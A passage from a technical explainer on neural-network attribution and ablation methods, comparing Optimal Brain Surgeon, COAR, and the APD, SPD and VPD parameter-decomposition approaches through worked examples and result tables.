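where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Consider a linear model with three inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, and x₃ is unrelated to both. The best weights are 1, 1 and 0.8, and the loss is half the squared error.

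| Weight deleted | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| w₃ | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Optimal Brain Damage would delete w₃ first. Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete w₁ and raise w₂ from 1 to 1.9, since x₂ carries nearly the same information as x₁. Every number in the table is exact because this loss is quadratic. The columns differ because Optimal Brain Damage keeps the remaining weights fixed, while Optimal Brain Surgeon lets them change.

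Optimal Brain Surgeon's 0.095 is the rise in loss after deleting w₁ and adjusting the other weights to compensate, so it doesn't measure what w₁ contributes to the current model. Ablation measures that contribution because it leaves the other weights fixed. The cross terms are still useful for ablation. Deleting w₁ and w₂ together raises the loss by 1.9, while their separate scores add up to only 1, and the cross term supplies the missing 0.9.

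The inverse Hessian of a network with 67 million weights would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so applying the method at that size requires approximating the inverse.

### Predicting what happens when many filters go at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested how well gradient times parameters predicts the effects of ablations. They divided networks into thousands of components, such as the filters of an image classifier (small groups of weights that scan the image for a pattern). They then set a random few per cent of the components to zero and checked how well the sum of the components' scores predicted the resulting margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

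They compared five ways of scoring components. Gradient times parameters multiplies each weight in a component by its derivative and adds up the products. Leave-one-out removes each component alone and measures the change exactly. Neuron conductance and internal influence adapt integrated gradients to internal parts of a network. Their own method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works in two steps:

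1. Remove many random sets of components, and record the output for each set.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the output from which components are present. Each component's coefficient is its score.

COAR is close to LIME, with filters in place of input features.

For a ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters removed, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs. The best of the other methods was leave-one-out, with 0.34. Shah and colleagues show the result for gradient times parameters only in a plot, but it can't have been above 0.34, since leave-one-out did best. (Their printed formulas for both methods give the output after removal minus the output before. The scores need the opposite sign to predict outputs in the way they describe, so this is presumably a slip in the text.)

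Gradient times parameters estimates the effect of removing one filter, and leave-one-out measures that effect exactly. Even a perfect local approximation for single filters would therefore score only 0.34 on this test, which removes about 1,136 of 22,720 filters at once. Most of the resulting effect depends on how the removed filters interact.

A quadratic approximation could in principle capture these interactions, but there are about 258 million pairs of filters, too many to compute and store for each image. A Hessian-vector product avoids computing every pair, but for any one set of filters it takes more computation than removing the set and running the network.

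COAR works better because its scores include the average effect of other components being absent. For a redundant pair like the earlier one, where the output is 1 if at least one component is present, the gradient and leave-one-out both give scores of zero. If each component is missing independently with probability α, removing one changes the output only when the other is already missing, so the regression gives each a score of α. With α at 5%, the predicted drop from removing both is 0.1, but the true drop is 1. With α at 50%, each score is ½, the Shapley value. The share of components removed plays the same role as the noise level in SmoothGrad. Shah and colleagues found that COAR predicted best when about the same share of components was removed in testing as in fitting.

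The table gives COAR's average correlations when the two shares were equal.

| Network | Components | Random ablations used | Share removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | about 2,300 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, children's stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

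A correlation of 0.65 means that a linear function accounts for about 42% of the variation in the output. Some of the rest comes from interactions, and some from fitting the function with only four or five random ablations per coefficient. The figure for GPT-2 may be high because its output is an average over all the tokens in a story, which smooths out sharp changes in individual predictions.

The comparison favours COAR in one respect, because the test uses the same kind of random ablations as the fit. But COAR also beat the other methods at all the other shares of ablated components that Shah and colleagues tried. Its larger drawback is the computation it needs. Scoring one image takes 100,000 runs of the ResNet-50, compared with one forward and one backward pass for gradient times parameters. COAR still did better than leave-one-out with 20,000 runs, but that is also far more computation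 than gradient times parameters needs.

COAR's scores were accurate enough to guide edits to networks. One classifier of celebrity photographs was only 47% accurate at recognising blond hair in men. Shah and colleagues used the scores from 20 photographs of blond men and 20 others to choose 26 filters. Setting those filters to zero raised accuracy for the worst group to 85%, although overall accuracy fell by 5%. This is good evidence that the scores identify filters that matter, because the researchers changed the network and measured the result on new images.

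### Components that run through several layers

COAR's user must choose the components in advance. Braun and colleagues developed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) to find them. They argue that a mechanism, such as the one that stores a particular fact, may use parts of many neurons in several layers, in which case no single filter or neuron corresponds to it. APD splits the full weight vector w into parameter components P₁, P₂ and so on, which sum to w and each have as many entries as w.

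Removing component P from the network means running it with the weights w − P. The linear estimate of the drop is g·P, which is gradient times parameters for a direction in weight space. A network with several outputs has one such estimate for each output, and APD combines them by taking their root mean square:

score of P = √(average over outputs of (g·P)²)

The components start out random. On each training batch, APD scores them all, keeps the few with the highest scores, and runs the network with only those. It then adjusts the components to bring the result closer to the original output. Other penalties keep the sum of the components close to w and push each component to be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank.

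The linear estimate therefore serves only to select which components to keep, and running the network tests that selection. If every score were ten times too large, the components would still rank in the same order. But overcounting can change the order when components pass through different numbers of layers. Take f = w₁w₂ + w₃ with weights (2, 3, 10), where w₃ stands for a route that skips a layer.

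| Component | True drop | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only one component can be kept, choosing by the linear scores keeps the wrong one. The quadratic estimate is correct in this example and takes one Hessian-vector product per component, but it would also be wrong for a component that passes through three or more matrices in sequence. The bias in the linear scores probably had little effect in the APD experiments, because the correct components within each toy network all passed through the same matrices.

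APD also assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Under this assumption, the network's mechanisms add up to its weight vector, and on any given input one can remove the unused mechanisms, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Despite the name, the output doesn't have to be a linear function of the weights, and it can depend on the remaining components in a very nonlinear way.

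The words "in any combination" exclude a kind of cheating. Someone could take unrelated networks that each perform one task well, call them components, and add one more equal to w minus their sum. The components would then add up to w, and a single one would be enough for each task, but they would have nothing to do with how the original network works. Removing only some of the unused components, or removing them halfway, would expose this, because the extra component would no longer cancel the others.

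Braun and colleagues tested the assumption on a small network that computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs, with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, although each neuron helped compute several of them. They then removed random halves of the components. The output barely changed in most cases when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those as well.

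Some of the components also carried part of a second function, so removing them did damage when that function was in use. More components had this fault in a similar network with its 50 neurons split between two layers. The results support the assumption for small networks with known mechanisms. They don't measure how accurate the linear scores are, because the known inputs, not the scores, determined which components were kept.

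APD needed careful tuning, and Braun and colleagues name the gradient attributions as one possible reason. In their smallest network, they had to compute the gradient from the current sum of the components instead of the original weights, but this change didn't help elsewhere. They expect larger errors in language models, where a saturated softmax in an attention layer makes the gradient nearly zero. This is the same problem as in the fireboat example, but inside the network.

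They suggest integrated gradients as a possible remedy, but the choice of path would matter. A path that removes only one component gives only what one extra run of the network, with that component removed, would measure. Shrinking all the weights together along the path wouldn't change the ranking in a bias-free ReLU network without skip connections.

### Sampled and adversarial ablations

The successors to APD no longer use gradients to decide which components matter. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made this change in stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on SPD.

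SPD also splits the network into smaller pieces than APD, whose components each take as much memory as the whole network. Each SPD subcomponent is part of one weight matrix and is the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

A second network looks at each input and gives every subcomponent an importance q between 0 and 1. (The subcomponents and this second network learn together.) An importance of 0 is a claim that one can remove the subcomponent by any amount without affecting the output. SPD tests the claims by multiplying each subcomponent by

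q + (1 − q)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with q = 1 stays as it is, while one with q = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. SPD then runs the network with these altered weights. Training penalises any change in the output, and it also penalises high importances, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only if the output needs it.

This method measures the effects of ablations instead of predicting them. Overcounting, saturation and dead gradients no longer distort the scores as they did in APD, because the network itself computes the effect of each partial removal. The random samples may still miss the combinations of removals that do damage.

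Random sampling often misses the combination of removals that changes the output most. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each contribute 0.1 to an output, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing a random amount of each typically changes the output by about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel. Removing only the 50 that push upwards lowers it by 5, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

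Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a search for the worst case. In their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gradient ascent chooses some of the values of r to make the output as different as possible from the original. Training then adjusts the subcomponents to keep the output close to the original under these values as well as random ones.

VPD was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. The decomposition left out the embedding matrices, which hold more than half of the parameters, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were still in use at the end of training, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text.

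The table shows the model's next-token prediction loss under several ways of removing subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
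| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that these numerically small gaps in loss are substantial. A model that keeps only the subcomponents with non-zero importance predicts text about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training.

The results under adversarial removal are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues ran gradient ascent for different numbers of steps and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions.

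| Steps of gradient ascent | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the altered model is far worse than one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The search could weaken subcomponents only to the extent that VPD had marked them as unimportant, and it had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in the batch.

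Strictly speaking, then, this decomposition fails the condition that one can remove unused parts in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't robust to long searches, but argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable. Their argument has some merit, because a long search over thousands of subcomponents can combine many tiny leftovers into a large effect that would never arise in normal use. But it leaves the acceptable number of search steps as a matter of judgement, and the verdict on the decomposition depends heavily on that number.

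### What gradients still do in these methods

VPD still uses first derivatives in two places, one of which is its search for harmful ablations. The search takes a gradient at every step. Each step relies on a linear approximation, but the step is short and the network runs again before the next one, so the errors don't build up as they do over a full ablation.

The other use is closer to ordinary attribution. To trace how a prediction comes about, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a graph that connects subcomponents in earlier layers to those in later ones. If a is the activation of the earlier subcomponent and b that of the later one, the strength of the connection is

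(∂b/∂a) × a × q

where q is again the importance of the earlier subcomponent. Without the factor q, this is gradient times input with a baseline of zero. The factor removes connections from subcomponents that the output doesn't need. It doesn't correct the estimate for those that remain.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on what lies between the two subcomponents. The matrices that feed a layer's neurons or prepare an attention layer's inputs receive a sum of earlier contributions that has passed only through a normalisation step. That step is only mildly nonlinear, so the gradient describes these connections almost completely. In the matrices after the neurons or the attention step, each subcomponent instead receives a mixture of many nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the attributions there measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't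 describe how they combine.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect far fewer such interactions than there would be if every subcomponent that feeds the neurons interacted with every other. If a layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic with months, interference between the two would cause mistakes, so training should prevent it.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked this with a rough measure of overlap between each pair of subcomponents. It multiplies how much the two connect to the same neurons by how often both are strongly active and important at the same position in a text. In the model's first layer, most pairs scored far below a subcomponent's overlap with itself. Many of the high scores came from related subcomponents, or from a few that overlapped with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more high scores, which they take as a possible sign that the decomposition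 of that layer went wrong.

The measure resembles the second-order interactive term with one factor missing. The model's neurons use the smooth function GELU. Suppose two subcomponents add u and v to a neuron's weighted sum z. The second-order interaction between them at that neuron is

u × v × GELU″(z)

The rough measure uses the sizes of the connections and activations that make up u and v, averaged separately. It leaves out the curvature GELU″(z), which is 0.80 at z = 0 but only −0.03 at z = 3, where GELU is almost a straight line. Two subcomponents that together bring a neuron to z = 3 would have a high overlap but almost no second-order interaction. Low overlap is therefore fairly good evidence that a pair doesn't interact at the neurons, but high overlap is weak evidence that it does.

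Including the curvature would take only one Hessian-vector product per subcomponent, but the result would still describe only small changes around the current activations, not the removal of a whole subcomponent.
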